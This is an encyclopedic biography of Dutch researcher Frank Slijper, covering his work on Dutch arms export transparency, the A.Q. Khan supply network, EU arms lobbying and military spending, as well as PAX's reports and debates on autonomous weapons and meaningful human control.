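# Frank Slijper: research on the arms trade and autonomous weapons

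## Career, employers and colleagues

Frank Slijper is a Dutch economist who has researched and campaigned against the arms trade for more than thirty years. He spent the first part of his career at the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade, a small organisation in Amsterdam, and now leads work on the arms trade at PAX, a peace organisation in Utrecht. Between 2017 and 2019 he wrote or co-wrote four PAX reports on weapons that select and attack targets with little human control. Those reports brought him into the debate on military artificial intelligence (AI), but the arms trade has remained his main subject.

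### Economics and the Dutch Campaign

Slijper holds a master's degree in general economics and international economic relations from the University of Groningen. He graduated in 1993 and specialised in Dutch military procurement and offsets, according to the author's note in *The emerging EU Military-Industrial Complex* (2005), his briefing on arms-industry lobbying in Brussels. An offset is work or investment that a foreign arms seller must place in the buying country in return for an order. For example, a fighter aircraft manufacturer might have to buy some parts from local firms.

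Offsets are a narrower subject than the arms trade as a whole, but a useful one for someone studying the Netherlands. They help a country build up an arms industry, which then looks for customers abroad. According to PAX's *Arms Trade*, most Dutch arms exports are parts and components for weapons that other countries assemble, and the Dutch authorities have hardly any control over where many of the finished weapons end up. Slijper returned to the subject long after his degree. *Power Projection* (2017), his study of Turkey's military build-up, describes how Turkey had made offsets a standard condition of its foreign purchases to develop its own arms industry.

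By 2005 Slijper had worked on the arms trade for thirteen years, so he must have started in about 1992, before he graduated. His employer then was the Campagne tegen Wapenhandel, the Dutch name of the Campaign Against Arms Trade. It now calls itself Stop Wapenhandel ("Stop the Arms Trade"), and its online archive of Slijper's work includes publications from before the name change. The Cairo Review names Wendela de Vries, a long-time researcher at Stop Wapenhandel, as a co-founder of the organisation.

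Stop Wapenhandel describes itself in *Information in English on this website* as an independent research and campaign group funded by donations from individual supporters and small foundations. It opposes arms exports to poor countries, undemocratic regimes and conflict areas, and campaigns against the governments, banks and pension funds that finance the industry. It shares its findings with activists, journalists and politicians. Slijper's job there combined research and campaigning from the start, and his publications from those years include a co-written handbook on Dutch arms exports.

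He was also a research associate of the Transnational Institute, an Amsterdam research institute that published his 2005 briefing. *Frank Slijper*, a short biography on the British political website openDemocracy, lists both posts and calls him a senior researcher at the Campaign.

### The move to PAX

That biography is undated, but it mentions a study of his from April 2013, so he was still at the Campaign then or had only just left. *To sign or not to sign* (2016), the May–June issue of the Swedish-based Life & Peace Institute's *Horn of Africa Bulletin*, includes an article by Slijper and introduces him as the leader of the arms trade project at PAX. He therefore changed employers between 2013 and 2016, but none of these biographies gives the year.

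PAX is larger than the organisation he left and has a broader scope, with arms exports as one subject among several. It works with partners in conflict areas to protect civilians and end armed violence. Since 2003 PAX has belonged to Control Arms, an international coalition that campaigned for the Arms Trade Treaty and now presses governments to apply it. The treaty, in force since December 2014, sets common rules for international arms transfers.

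Slijper's job title varies slightly between sources. PAX called him its "arms trade programme leader" in *The arms trade in the Horn of Africa*, a news item on a report he co-wrote, and its "arms trade expert" in *Turkey wants to kick arms dependence habit*. The Dutch magazine OneWorld calls him *programmaleider Wapenhandel* (programme leader for the arms trade) in an undated profile that credits him with 25 years of research and so probably dates from 2017 or 2018. PAX's contact page listed him as Project Leader Arms Trade around late 2019 and still used that title in 2026. The "programme" and "project" titles seem to refer to the same job.

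PAX's *Killer Robots* and the Clingendael Spectator, the magazine of a Dutch foreign-policy think tank, both name Slijper's colleague Daan Kayser as project leader for autonomous weapons. The Spectator places Kayser in PAX's humanitarian disarmament team. Slijper therefore wrote about these weapons as an arms-trade specialist alongside the people who ran the campaign on them. His background shows in the 2017 report, where nearly every entry on a weapon names the manufacturer and the known buyers.

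According to OneWorld, his job also includes lobbying national governments, the European Union and the United Nations for PAX, together with organisations in the Netherlands and abroad. His reports come from an organisation that has already decided what it wants governments and companies to do, so their evidence is worth checking with that in mind. PAX has sometimes brought in outsiders for the technical parts, as when it commissioned Armament Research Services, a weapons analysis consultancy, to review the technical basis of the 2017 report.

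### Killer robots and the campaign against them

PAX first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011. Two years later it helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for an international treaty on these weapons and has since grown to more than 200 non-governmental organisations in over 60 countries. States have discussed the weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts or bans particular kinds of arms. They put autonomous weapons on its agenda in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. In December 2016 they agreed to replace these meetings with a more formal group of governmental experts. Slijper's first report on the subject came out in November 2017.

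"Killer robot" is the popular name for a lethal autonomous weapon. Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019), in *State of AI*, define this as a weapon that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. The definition covers any weapon that can do this, whatever it looks like, so a tank, a fighter jet or a ship could qualify.

*Meaningful human control* is the degree of human judgement over a use of force that PAX wants the law to require. Most of the argument is about what this phrase means, because states that accept the idea can still disagree about how much a person must know and decide before a weapon fires.

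Human control has to cover what specialists call the *critical functions*, which are identifying, selecting and attacking a target. Navigation, take-off and refuelling do not count. An aircraft that can land itself on a carrier is not a lethal autonomous weapon on this definition as long as a person decides what it attacks. Slijper (2017), in *Where to draw the line*, used "automated" for systems in which a person keeps meaningful control of the critical functions, and "autonomous" for systems in which nobody does. He acknowledged that nobody had formally agreed on this distinction. He found that manufacturers blurred it further by advertising some products as autonomous when "automated" would have been more accurate, and the reverse.

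*Loitering munitions* come up repeatedly in these discussions. They are a cross between a drone and a missile, and they circle over an area until they strike a target. The circling gives an operator time to choose what to hit, but it also gives a weapon with the right sensors time to find a target without the operator, so the category includes both closely supervised weapons and some of the most autonomous ones in service.

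PAX objects to autonomous weapons mainly on ethical grounds, holding that a machine should never make a decision about life and death because handing over that decision violates human dignity. It also has practical objections. In 2017 Slijper asked whether the weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, who would answer for an unlawful attack, and whether governments that had them would use force more readily. PAX does not treat better technology as an answer, because the ethical objection would remain even if engineers solved the targeting problems.

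Several governments define "autonomous" much more narrowly than PAX does. Gronlund (2019) gives two examples in *State of AI*, which summarizes the PAX report of that name for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI. France reserved the term for weapons with no human supervision after activation and no place in a chain of command. Britain described an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher level intent and direction". A munition that matches sensor readings against a stored list of targets would probably meet neither definition, even if no person approved the strike. A ban that used the French or British definition could therefore fail to cover many of the weapons that worry PAX.

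### Who wrote the reports

Slijper is the sole author of the first of the four reports, *Where to draw the line*, from November 2017. He thanked Kayser and another colleague, Miriam Struyk, for their input.

The other three appeared in 2019 in a PAX series called *Reprogramming War*, meant to dissuade companies and researchers from contributing to lethal autonomous weapons. The 2017 report precedes the series, whose fourth and last part, on universities, came out in 2020. PAX credits the April 2019 report, on states, to Slijper, Alice Beck and Kayser. Beck was PAX's project officer for autonomous weapons, so two of the three worked on the subject as their main job. Maaike Beenes joined them for the August report on technology companies. Slijper wrote the November report, *Slippery Slope*, alone; it covers the arms industry, the sector he knew best.

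Press coverage has made it unclear who led the two joint reports. Gronlund called Kayser the "lead author" of the April report, while the news agency AFP called Slijper the lead author of the August one. PAX did not name a lead author for the April report. It listed Slijper first, in an order that is not alphabetical, and named Kayser as the project contact. Most likely, Gronlund was quoting Kayser as the project's spokesman and assumed that he had also led the writing. Slijper's position in the list suggests that he did a large share of the work, but it does not show who wrote which chapter, so it is safest to treat both reports as joint work.

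Kayser and Beck also took the argument about technology companies to Dutch foreign-policy readers. Both have an opinion article in the Clingendael Spectator under the title "Don't Be Evil: should the tech sector prevent killer robots?", which echoes the title of the August report, *Don't be evil?*

### Later work on autonomous weapons

Kayser continued the research after 2019. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022) describes ten weapons whose features might help states decide what to regulate. He wrote it for a research project by Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign's current name) and PAX. Its approach is close to that of Slijper's 2017 inventory.

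A longer study, *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), followed in October 2023. Slijper appears only in its acknowledgements, so he was still advising on the subject but no longer writing the reports.

The 2023 study also changed the definition. Kayser and Pletsch call a weapon autonomous if it detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs, without a person directly choosing that target. This definition is much broader than the earlier one and covers the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, air-defence guns that have fired automatically at incoming missiles for many years. Kayser and Pletsch explain that such guns have caused much less concern because they stay in one position, have their user close by, and fire at simple targets such as projectiles in the sky.

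In 2017 and 2019 the lack of meaningful human control was part of what made a weapon "autonomous", so PAX could simply demand a ban on the whole class. With the broader definition, control becomes a separate test. Kayser and Pletsch set three conditions for passing it:

- The user understands how the weapon works, and above all what might trigger it to use force. This need not be an engineer's understanding: a driver can control a car without knowing the details of the engine.
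- The user understands the place where the weapon will operate, including whether civilians are present.
- The user can limit how long the weapon operates, over what area, and against which types of target.

A person who meets all three conditions should be able to predict the effects of an attack and explain them afterwards. The paper proposes banning weapons that make any of the conditions impossible to meet, banning all autonomous weapons that target people, and regulating the rest. This defines "meaningful human control" more fully than Slijper's reports did, although it does not specify how large an area or how long a time would be too much.

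Support among governments grew over the same period. Slijper counted 19 states in favour of a ban in 2017. By 2023 about 100 states wanted a legally binding instrument, according to Kayser and Pletsch, though some would accept less than a full ban. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few opponents have held up a treaty there. In 2024 the UN General Assembly set up its own informal consultations.

PAX examined companies again in *When algorithms go to war*, a joint report with the campaign group Privacy International. The report looks at military contracts held by technology firms such as Microsoft and Amazon alongside the largest arms producers, and argues that the two sectors are merging.

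Slijper has also continued to research arms exports and the money behind them, which he already worked on at the Dutch Campaign. In April 2026 he and two PAX colleagues published *Invested in War* (Gerritse, Slijper and Muñoz, 2026), a study of large European pension funds and insurers that invest in companies selling weapons to governments with records of serious human rights violations.

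## Research on arms exports and the arms lobby

Most of Slijper's arms-trade research starts from records that governments and companies produced for their own purposes: export licences, budgets, membership lists of advisory groups, court files and reports in the trade press. These records often show who sold what or who attended which meeting, but they give much less evidence of why a government made a decision, and some of his conclusions depend on those reasons.

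### Opening the Dutch export files

Until 1998 the Dutch government published only total figures for arms exports, split between NATO countries and all others, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Long road to arms exports transparency, the Dutch case* (2016). In February 2000 the Dutch Campaign and Argos, a Dutch radio programme, used the freedom of information law to request all government papers on the arms trade. Slijper and his colleague Martin Broek used some 16,000 of the released pages for their handbook *Explosieve materie* ("Explosive Material"), published in November 2003. The legal procedure ended after more than eight years and 17,000 pages, according to a summary of the Argos episode *Dienst Speciale Interventies*.

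The files covered individual licences from the 1990s in more detail than members of parliament had ever received. Parliament then demanded the same information, and in 2004 the government produced its first month-by-month report on licences. Stop Wapenhandel believes the request helped convince officials that openness would not hurt trade. A leak to the press in 1997 and the more open climate after the Cold War had already encouraged disclosure.

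In Stop Wapenhandel's *Arms Report the Netherlands June 2003-June 2004* (2004), Slijper and Broek concluded that Dutch export controls were lax and that the government actively promoted the trade it regulated. They found that ministers and the crown prince helped at foreign arms fairs. Small arms and ammunition accounted for a fifth of all export licences, even though the government supported a campaign against the illegal trade in small arms. In 2002 the government also quietly dropped a duty to report military orders for goods outside the control lists, a trade worth an estimated €100 million a year. One such order was for work on a naval base at Karwar in India, which was to house part of that country's nuclear forces.

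The findings on offsets matter most for Slijper's later work. Dutch companies made parts for American F-16 fighters and Apache helicopters under offset deals. The Dutch authorities hardly ever asked for end-user certificates, in which a buyer declares where goods will end up, because they considered American export policy sufficient. Yet the United States sold these aircraft to countries such as Israel, Turkey and Taiwan, which the Netherlands normally treated as sensitive destinations for its arms. For the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, the Netherlands had already agreed that the United States alone would choose the customers.

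The licence files had large gaps. Officials had removed weapon types and company names. Broek and Slijper (2003) complained in *Country Report Dutch Arms Trade October 2002* that the types were whited out even in a semi-confidential list for parliament, which covered almost 1,300 licences issued in 2001. A licence also permits a sale but does not prove delivery, and trade that needs no licence does not appear in the files. The later monthly reports have not solved all of these problems. In 2016 Stop Wapenhandel could still only guess what the Netherlands had exported to Venezuela for €20 million the year before, with naval radar as one possibility.

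In June 2003 the government told parliament that military operations in Indonesia relied mainly on the army, which made earlier sales of naval equipment look harmless. Someone had forgotten to delete internal notes from the published answers. Broek and Slijper found that a civil servant had written in these notes that he was not sure the claim was true, but that it was handy to make it.

Under a motion of December 2011, the Dutch government uses a fast procedure to notify parliament of certain arms export licences worth more than €2 million. The procedure mainly applies to complete weapon systems for countries outside the EU and NATO, so it does not cover many exports of components.

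### A.Q. Khan's Dutch supplier

Controls are hardest to apply to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Slijper's most detailed case is Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. From 1972 to 1975, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by three countries, and obtained secret centrifuge technology there. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, vd Keur and colleagues, 2004), a Greenpeace report Slijper co-wrote, attributed his access to the technology to poor security and to help from former teachers and colleagues, some of whom did not realise what they were doing.

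In *Project Butter Factory*, Slijper (2007) then followed Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had studied with Khan in Delft. Slijper combined declassified government reports with court testimony and material journalists had obtained. Slebos had told a court in 1985 that he had supplied Khan's project regularly since 1977. His former employer recalled warning security staff at Urenco's Dutch branch that Slebos had a suitcase of centrifuge drawings and was about to fly to Pakistan. The staff asked the employer why he did not go along and grab the suitcase.

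Like Slijper, Hibbs (2006) concluded in *The Unmaking of a Nuclear Smuggler* that Slebos had played a key role in Khan's procurement network for more than 25 years. In December 2005 a Dutch court convicted Slebos over five exports without a licence, including graphite and bearings. Slijper (2005), in *Key Khan network middleman convicted*, reported a sentence of one year in prison, with eight months suspended. In January 2009 the appeal court raised this to 18 months, with six suspended, and imposed €135,000 in fines, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Press release Dr. A.Q. Khan Case*.

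It is less clear why the authorities took so long. Slijper showed that Dutch and foreign secret services knew about the trade early on, but he could not tell how far they had tolerated it and how far they had failed to cooperate. The former prime minister Ruud Lubbers said the Americans had twice told the Dutch not to arrest Khan, which suggests at least some deliberate tolerance. *WOB*, Stop Wapenhandel's online collection of released documents, includes a 2005 report by the state archives inspectorate on how the Amsterdam judiciary had lost Khan's criminal file.

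### The arms lobby in Brussels

Slijper's 2005 briefing examined the people who influence the rules, beginning with the European Defence Agency. EU foreign ministers had set up the agency in July 2004 to coordinate military research and procurement and to strengthen the arms industry. Its planned budget for 2005 was only €25 million, with 80 staff, but Slijper was more worried about its mandate. The proposed EU Constitution would have obliged member states "progressively to improve their military capabilities", so he thought it an illusion that joint procurement would reduce defence budgets.

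He then looked at three advisory groups that the European Commission had set up, each with a strong industry presence:

- **STAR 21**, on aerospace, reported in 2002. Seven industry representatives sat with five commissioners, the EU's foreign policy chief and two members of the European Parliament. They wanted more research money and "convergence in export control policies".
- **LeaderSHIP 2015**, on shipbuilding, reported in 2003. Most of the companies involved built both civilian and naval ships. The group asked for harmonised export rules.
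- **The Group of Personalities**, on security research, reported in 2004. Besides two commissioners it had 25 members, eight of them from arms-producing companies. It wanted at least €1 billion a year for security research.

Besides membership lists, which prove little on their own, Slijper had an insider's account. Jan Dekker, who had chaired the Dutch research institute TNO and sat in the Group of Personalities, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that with such groups, you think of something and bring together people "who you know will say what you want". He added that the Commission had invited members of parliament to neutralise opposition. TNO later won a part in four of the first twelve research projects.

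Slijper's most serious claim was that this lobbying threatened the EU's 1998 Code of Conduct on arms exports. Under the code, governments were supposed to refuse sales to human rights abusers and conflict zones, but each government interpreted the criteria for itself. When companies build a weapon in several countries, one strict government can hold up the whole sale by refusing to license the parts made there, so industry wanted a "level playing field".

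Six of the main producing countries, including France, Germany and Britain, already had an agreement that let them approve customers through secret lists. Slijper feared that the agency would extend this arrangement to the whole EU, and that the largest and least restrictive exporters would then set the standard. His evidence for the agency's plans included a job advertisement from late 2004 that mentioned applying the agreement's rules across the EU. The advertisement was a clever find, but weak evidence for a forecast about EU policy.

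### Access and influence: the 13 experts

The clearest example in the briefing is a hearing held by the defence working group of the convention that drafted the proposed Constitution in 2002 and 2003. Three of the 13 experts invited to advise the group came from the arms industry: one from BAE Systems, one from the aerospace company EADS (now Airbus), and the president of a European industry association. The others included senior officials and military figures, and none of the 13 represented civil society.

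Industry had almost a quarter of the places and could explain its wishes directly to the people drafting the text, while peace and human rights organisations could not. This is good evidence of unequal access, though Slijper conceded that civil society might have pushed harder to be heard.

The numbers do not establish how much the three men influenced the working group. That would require knowing what they asked for, what the group already intended, and what it changed after hearing them. Slijper acknowledged that their contributions were not public. The final text gave the agency the task of strengthening the defence industry, which suited the companies. But Britain and France, which both had large arms industries to protect, also backed an agency at a summit in February 2003, so the same article might well have appeared without the hearing.

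Research funding allows a slightly better test of the effect of lobbying, because both the request and the result are public. The Group of Personalities asked for at least €1 billion a year for security research alone. In April 2005 the Commission proposed about €500 million a year for security and space together. The industry got a new source of money, but at most half of what it wanted. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of lobbying, because the commissioners who convened the group also favoured such research.

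### The agency after five years

By 2009 the European Defence Agency looked much weaker than Slijper had feared. In *Potentially powerful*, Slijper (2009) found that its achievements were still mainly symbolic. The agency had introduced a voluntary code to open national arms markets to foreign bidders. By February 2009, governments had awarded 182 of the contracts advertised under the code, but only 42 went to foreign suppliers. Most large orders still went to national companies.

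He was equally sceptical about a second voluntary code, which aimed to reduce offsets gradually. He expected smaller countries to keep demanding offsets as long as a few large countries dominated production. Plans to merge Europe's armoured-vehicle programmes had also produced little. Industry leaders complained that the agency moved too slowly, although they had easy access to it.

National governments did not want to give up control over procurement, and the agency could not force them to. This undermines the simplest reading of the 2005 briefing, that well-connected companies get what they want.

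### Military spending and the debt crisis

In *Guns, Debt and Corruption* (2013), Slijper argued that high military spending had helped cause the debt crisis in southern Europe and that governments were protecting arms purchases while cutting social services. EU countries spent €194 billion on their armed forces in 2010. Between 2006 and 2010, equipment budgets rose from €38.8 billion to €42.9 billion while personnel costs fell from €110 billion to €98.7 billion, so the cuts fell on soldiers' jobs, pay and pensions rather than on weapons.

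The report also covers corruption. Investigators had identified more than a dozen suspicious consulting and brokerage agreements around Portugal's billion-euro purchase of two submarines in 2004. These agreements cost the country at least €34 million. Greek authorities were investigating as many as eight arms deals for possible bribes.

The argument about debt is strongest for Greece. According to Slijper's figures, Greece spent an average of 2.8% of its GDP on the military between 2002 and 2010, compared with an EU average of 1.6% in 2010. Over nine years, the difference adds up to about 11% of one year's GDP, and earlier decades of high spending would add to that. Military spending therefore made the debt problem worse, but it was not the main cause, since Greek public debt was well above 100% of GDP.

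The argument is weaker for other countries. Spain's military budget rose by 29% between 2000 and 2008 but averaged only 1.1% of GDP from 2002 to 2010. Ireland spent the least of all, yet had a severe crisis, which Slijper accepted had nothing to do with its armed forces.

### The 2005 forecasts two decades later

Slijper's 2005 warning about export rules has partly come true, though in a different way. In 2008 the EU approved a directive, proposed by the Commission, that made it easier to move military goods between member states. Slijper saw this as turning the six-country arrangement into EU-wide policy. The Netherlands may soon go further. Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2026), a record of a January debate in the Dutch lower house, includes a motion noting that the government has applied to join the "Aachen treaty" with Germany, France and Spain. Under this agreement, the country of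 the final producer controls exports, which is very close to what Slijper warned about.

EU governments kept the common criteria, however, and in December 2008 they replaced the Code of Conduct with a legally binding Common Position. National governments still use it to block sales. According to Stop Wapenhandel, eight of the 13 refusals in the Dutch report of July 2016 concerned the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, mostly on human rights grounds.

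Slijper correctly predicted that EU funding for military research would grow. The European Defence Fund, launched in 2021, has a budget of almost €8 billion over seven years. In 2025 the EU agreed to lend member states up to €150 billion for arms purchases. Member states' total defence spending reached €343 billion in 2024, and the European Defence Agency expected about €381 billion for 2025.

Most of this increase in military spending came not from lobbying but from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and doubts about American protection, which changed what governments and many voters wanted. In 2009, Slijper called NATO's spending target of 2% of GDP unrealistic and politically unjustified. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to aim for 3.5% on core defence by 2035.

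Arguments for a stronger European arms industry already existed when Slijper wrote. In 2005 EU countries were running 23 separate programmes to buy armoured vehicles, which wasted money, and their reliance on American weapons left them dependent on US decisions. Slijper replied that pooling procurement should then lead to lower spending. That follows if governments want the same forces for less money, but since 2022 they have wanted larger ones. His findings on offsets also give some support to the case for a European industry, since they show how much say the US has over weapons that contain Dutch parts. A European fighter would end that dependence, although under the Aachen rules the Dutch might hand the decision to France or Germany instead.

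### F-35 parts for Israel

In 2003, *Explosieve materie* identified a problem that PAX later took to court. A warehouse at Woensdrecht air base in the Netherlands stores American-owned F-35 parts and supplies them to several countries, including Israel. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, PAX, Oxfam Novib and The Rights Forum sued the Dutch state to stop the deliveries to Israel.

The district court in The Hague rejected their claim in December 2023, holding that the government had wide discretion in such decisions. The appeal court reversed this in February 2024. It found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s in serious violations of international humanitarian law, and ordered the state to stop the exports within seven days. Dutch parts could still reach Israel through the United States, so the three organisations went back to court. In July 2024 the district court ruled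 that the state was complying with the order.

The Supreme Court decided the state's appeal in October 2025. It held that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself, and gave the government six weeks to reassess the export licence. The ban remained in force in the meantime. On 14 November 2025 PAX announced that the government had accepted that the exports would stay banned.

The organisations brought the case, and Slijper was not a party to it. His public role was to share the announcement of the result on the social network Bluesky, where he added that the ban would hold "for as long as it lasts".

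## Inventories of weapons and national programmes

When Slijper researched autonomous weapons, he had no equivalent of the Dutch licence files. Governments and manufacturers keep most details of targeting software secret, and many of the weapons were still prototypes. He and his colleagues therefore worked from public sources such as company brochures, the defence press, official strategies and speeches. They produced a survey of weapons in 2017 and one of countries in 2019.

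### Choosing the weapons

*Where to draw the line* describes 25 systems in eight categories, from loitering munitions and unmanned aircraft to gun turrets for guarding borders. Slijper looked for systems that automate the critical functions and concentrated on those that move around and search for targets. Each entry describes the system, its maker and buyers, and how far its operation is automated.

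He applied these criteria loosely. The list includes the Patriot, an air-defence system that entered service with the US Army in 1984, and some unarmed machines, such as a South Korean prison guard robot. It also includes a Chinese device that kills mosquitoes with a laser and an Australian underwater robot that injects starfish with poison. Slijper added these to show how hard it is to separate civilian from military targeting technology. The makers of the mosquito laser had already shown it at a Polish arms fair.

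The selection also depended on what was easy to find, and Slijper acknowledged that public information on Russia and China was scarcer. Fourteen of the 25 systems come from the United States or Israel. None is Russian, and the only Chinese entries are the mosquito laser and a security robot. The inventory is good evidence that many kinds of weapons had automated functions by 2017, but it cannot show which countries were ahead.

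Slijper gives no details of the technical review by Armament Research Services. The consultancy's database was also his source for sightings of the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, in Syria and Iraq. Outside experts could have corrected a wrong range or warhead weight, but they are unlikely to have seen the software that picks the targets.

### Harpy and Harop

Two loitering munitions made by Israel Aerospace Industries illustrate Slijper's distinction between "autonomous" and "automated". The Harpy is 2.1 metres long, carries a 15 kg warhead and can fly for nine hours. Soldiers launch it from a vehicle behind the battle zone, and it then detects signals from enemy radars and attacks the source. The company's brochure calls it a "fire and forget" autonomous weapon. People decide when and where to launch it but do not choose which radar it destroys.

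The Harop, also known as Harpy 2, is slightly larger than the Harpy and has the same size of warhead, a flight time of six hours and a range of 1,000 km. The manufacturer also advertises autonomous operation for the Harop, but with a "man-in-the-loop" and the ability to abort an attack. Slijper took this to mean that a soldier could step in to prevent an unintended strike. By his definitions, the Harpy would be autonomous and the Harop automated.

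The difference therefore depends on one function listed in a brochure. An abort button does not ensure that a soldier is watching, has time to react, or still has a working radio link. The power to stop an attack is also a weaker safeguard than a duty to approve it, because if a distracted operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead.

An enemy air-defence radar is normally a lawful target, so the Harpy is less likely to hit civilians than a weapon that searches for people or vehicles. But the area around a radar can change a lot in nine hours. Slijper's two categories don't reflect either point, but Kayser and Pletsch later included both in their conditions for human control.

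In an interview in early 2020, Slijper singled out loitering munitions as especially worrying, unlike older automated weapons that defend a fixed position.

### Seven countries in 2019

*State of AI* covers the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea. For each country, Slijper and colleagues describe national AI policy, the military's plans and projects, and its cooperation with companies and universities. A separate box gives the government's position in the UN talks.

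According to *Goodbye World*, a reposted 2019 news article, Slijper told a journalist that he could not think of any state they had missed, though there was always "a number eight". Turkey had a good claim to be that eighth country, since his 2017 inventory included a Turkish loitering munition meant to become largely autonomous and fly in swarms. In the 2020 interview he named Turkey, Pakistan, India and the United Arab Emirates as producers, and pointed out that a country does not need a large arms industry to make such weapons.

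The chapter on the United States, for example, covers the executive order on American leadership in AI that President Trump signed in February 2019. The order provided no new funding. The Pentagon published its own AI strategy a day later. Of the seven countries, only the United States had an official policy on autonomous weapons, a Pentagon directive from 2012. The directive prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from choosing new targets by itself if it loses contact with its operator.

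The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force" but does not define them. In 2016 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, went further, promising that "there will always be a man in the loop" for life-and-death decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson later advised journalists not to describe this as a requirement, because the directive does not contain the phrase. Slijper and colleagues presented the two statements together, showing that the promise was weaker than it sounded.

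ATLAS, one of the military projects, is an army programme to help combat vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews can by hand. A person apparently still makes the final decision to attack. CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let groups of drones find and engage targets with minimal supervision where an enemy disrupts communications.

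The last part of the chapter covers outside partners. Carnegie Mellon and Cornell universities worked on OFFSET, a DARPA programme for swarms of 250 or more drones and ground robots in cities. Microsoft, Oracle and IBM bid for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth a reported $10 billion. The chapter describes the situation in early 2019. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and reissued the directive in 2023, again without defining "appropriate levels".

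The other chapters make it possible to compare what governments said at the UN with what their militaries and companies were building or using:

| Country | Position in the UN talks, up to March 2019 | Example of a system |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Too early to negotiate; autonomy can help forces obey the law | ATLAS targeting system |
| China | Ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development | Blowfish A2 helicopter drone |
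| Russia | Sought shorter meetings; stressed the benefits | Okhotnik strike drone, with human approval for attacks |
| Britain | A legal ban would have no practical effect | Taranis experimental drone |
| France | A political declaration instead of a treaty | nEUROn experimental drone |
| Israel | No pre-emptive ban; stressed the humanitarian advantages | Harpy |
| South Korea | Against regulation; worried about civilian research | SGR-A1 sentry gun |

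South Korea told the UN in 2015 that it was wary of weapons without meaningful human control. Yet it had used the SGR-A1 on its border with North Korea. This gun has an unsupervised mode in which it can fire at intruders without further human input. Slijper and colleagues do not establish whether soldiers ever used that mode.

In all seven countries, the armed forces wanted help from civilian researchers. PAX therefore addressed the rest of the *Reprogramming War* series to technology companies, arms producers and universities. In the 2019 interview, Slijper explained why technology workers needed the warning more than others: "If you work for an arms company, you know what you're working for."

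In *Conflicted intelligence*, Beck, Beenes and Kayser (2020) cover the universities; Slijper is named only in the acknowledgements. Their main example is KAIST, a South Korean university that opened a research centre with the arms producer Hanwha in 2018. KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons after more than 50 researchers threatened a boycott. They advise other universities to make the same commitment publicly, have an ethics committee assess new projects, and write the restriction into their contracts.

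### Losing control by degrees

Slijper's main argument appears in almost the same words in both reports. Autonomy ranges from simple automation to full independence, and weapons can become more autonomous one function at a time. Engineers might first enable a drone to fly by itself, then to recognise vehicles, then to follow one, and finally to attack it. Each step has a sensible military purpose, such as a faster reaction or a smaller crew, so people could lose control over the use of force without any government having decided that they should. Slijper therefore wanted states to agree on a legal limit in advance.

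The best support for this comes from the developers. A Russian state agency for military research expected combat robots to do more by themselves, "with a gradual reduction in the role of the operator". The head of the innovation centre at the Israeli arms company Rafael said that when an armoured vehicle is engaging four targets at different angles, its two crew members "need to step back and let the computer do the job". ATLAS illustrates a subtler problem, which is that if a computer proposes targets three times faster, the person who approves the attacks may have less time to think about each one.

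But the reports also contain examples of humans keeping or gaining control. The Harop, which followed the Harpy, gave the operator more control. The South Korean company DoDAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to fire automatically, but added safeguards because all its customers asked for them. The operator must now enter a password and then give a manual command to fire. According to a 2018 Pentagon strategy report, commanders were reluctant to give up control to autonomous weapons, partly because they lacked confidence in machine learning.

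Armies have good reasons of their own to keep control of their weapons, so full autonomy is not inevitable. A legal limit would still serve a purpose. A DoDAAM engineer said that automatic firing had posed no technical problem, so the safeguard against it depends on what customers want, and they could change their minds during a war.

### Objections and replies

Better technology could weaken PAX's legal objection that an autonomous weapon may break the laws of war, though it would not settle who should answer for an unlawful attack. It would not weaken PAX's ethical objection that a machine should not decide who dies.

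The security objection is that opposing systems might react to each other in unexpected ways and escalate a conflict before people could intervene. Better weapons could increase this risk because more states would want them.

The US government replied to the legal objection at the CCW meeting in April 2018, saying that autonomy and machine learning could help forces apply the laws of war, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force. Israel similarly argued that autonomy could make targeting more precise, and Russia argued that machines would avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

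This argument is serious because frightened and exhausted soldiers make terrible mistakes, and if autonomous weapons made fewer, more civilians would die under a ban. PAX would still want the ban, so its ethical position requires accepting those deaths.

The argument is weaker as a case for removing people altogether, because an operator can also use better sensors and software to check a target before approving an attack. Full autonomy adds an advantage mainly when approval is impossible or too slow, such as when an enemy jams the radio link or fires many missiles at once. In 2019, neither side had much evidence from combat about which errors would be more common.

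Britain objected instead that it would be impractical to ban an "undefined concept". This is fair criticism of the 2017 report, whose test is whether a person remains "in the loop". Someone who picks every target from live video clearly has control, and someone who launches a Harpy has very little. The test is unclear for an operator who can only abort an attack, or who routinely approves whatever the computer suggests.

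Laws often deal with matters of degree. Speed limits work even though no particular speed separates safe from dangerous driving. In 2016, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested that states work out the necessary elements of human control themselves, which they can hardly do if they refuse to negotiate until a definition exists.

In 2019, Slijper cited the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. The protocol restricts one military use of a technology with many civilian uses, so the comparison helps address the worry that regulation would hold back civilian research. It is less helpful on enforcement, because a drone with an autonomous attack mode can look exactly like one without it, and a software update might turn one into the other.

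### Relying on manufacturers' descriptions

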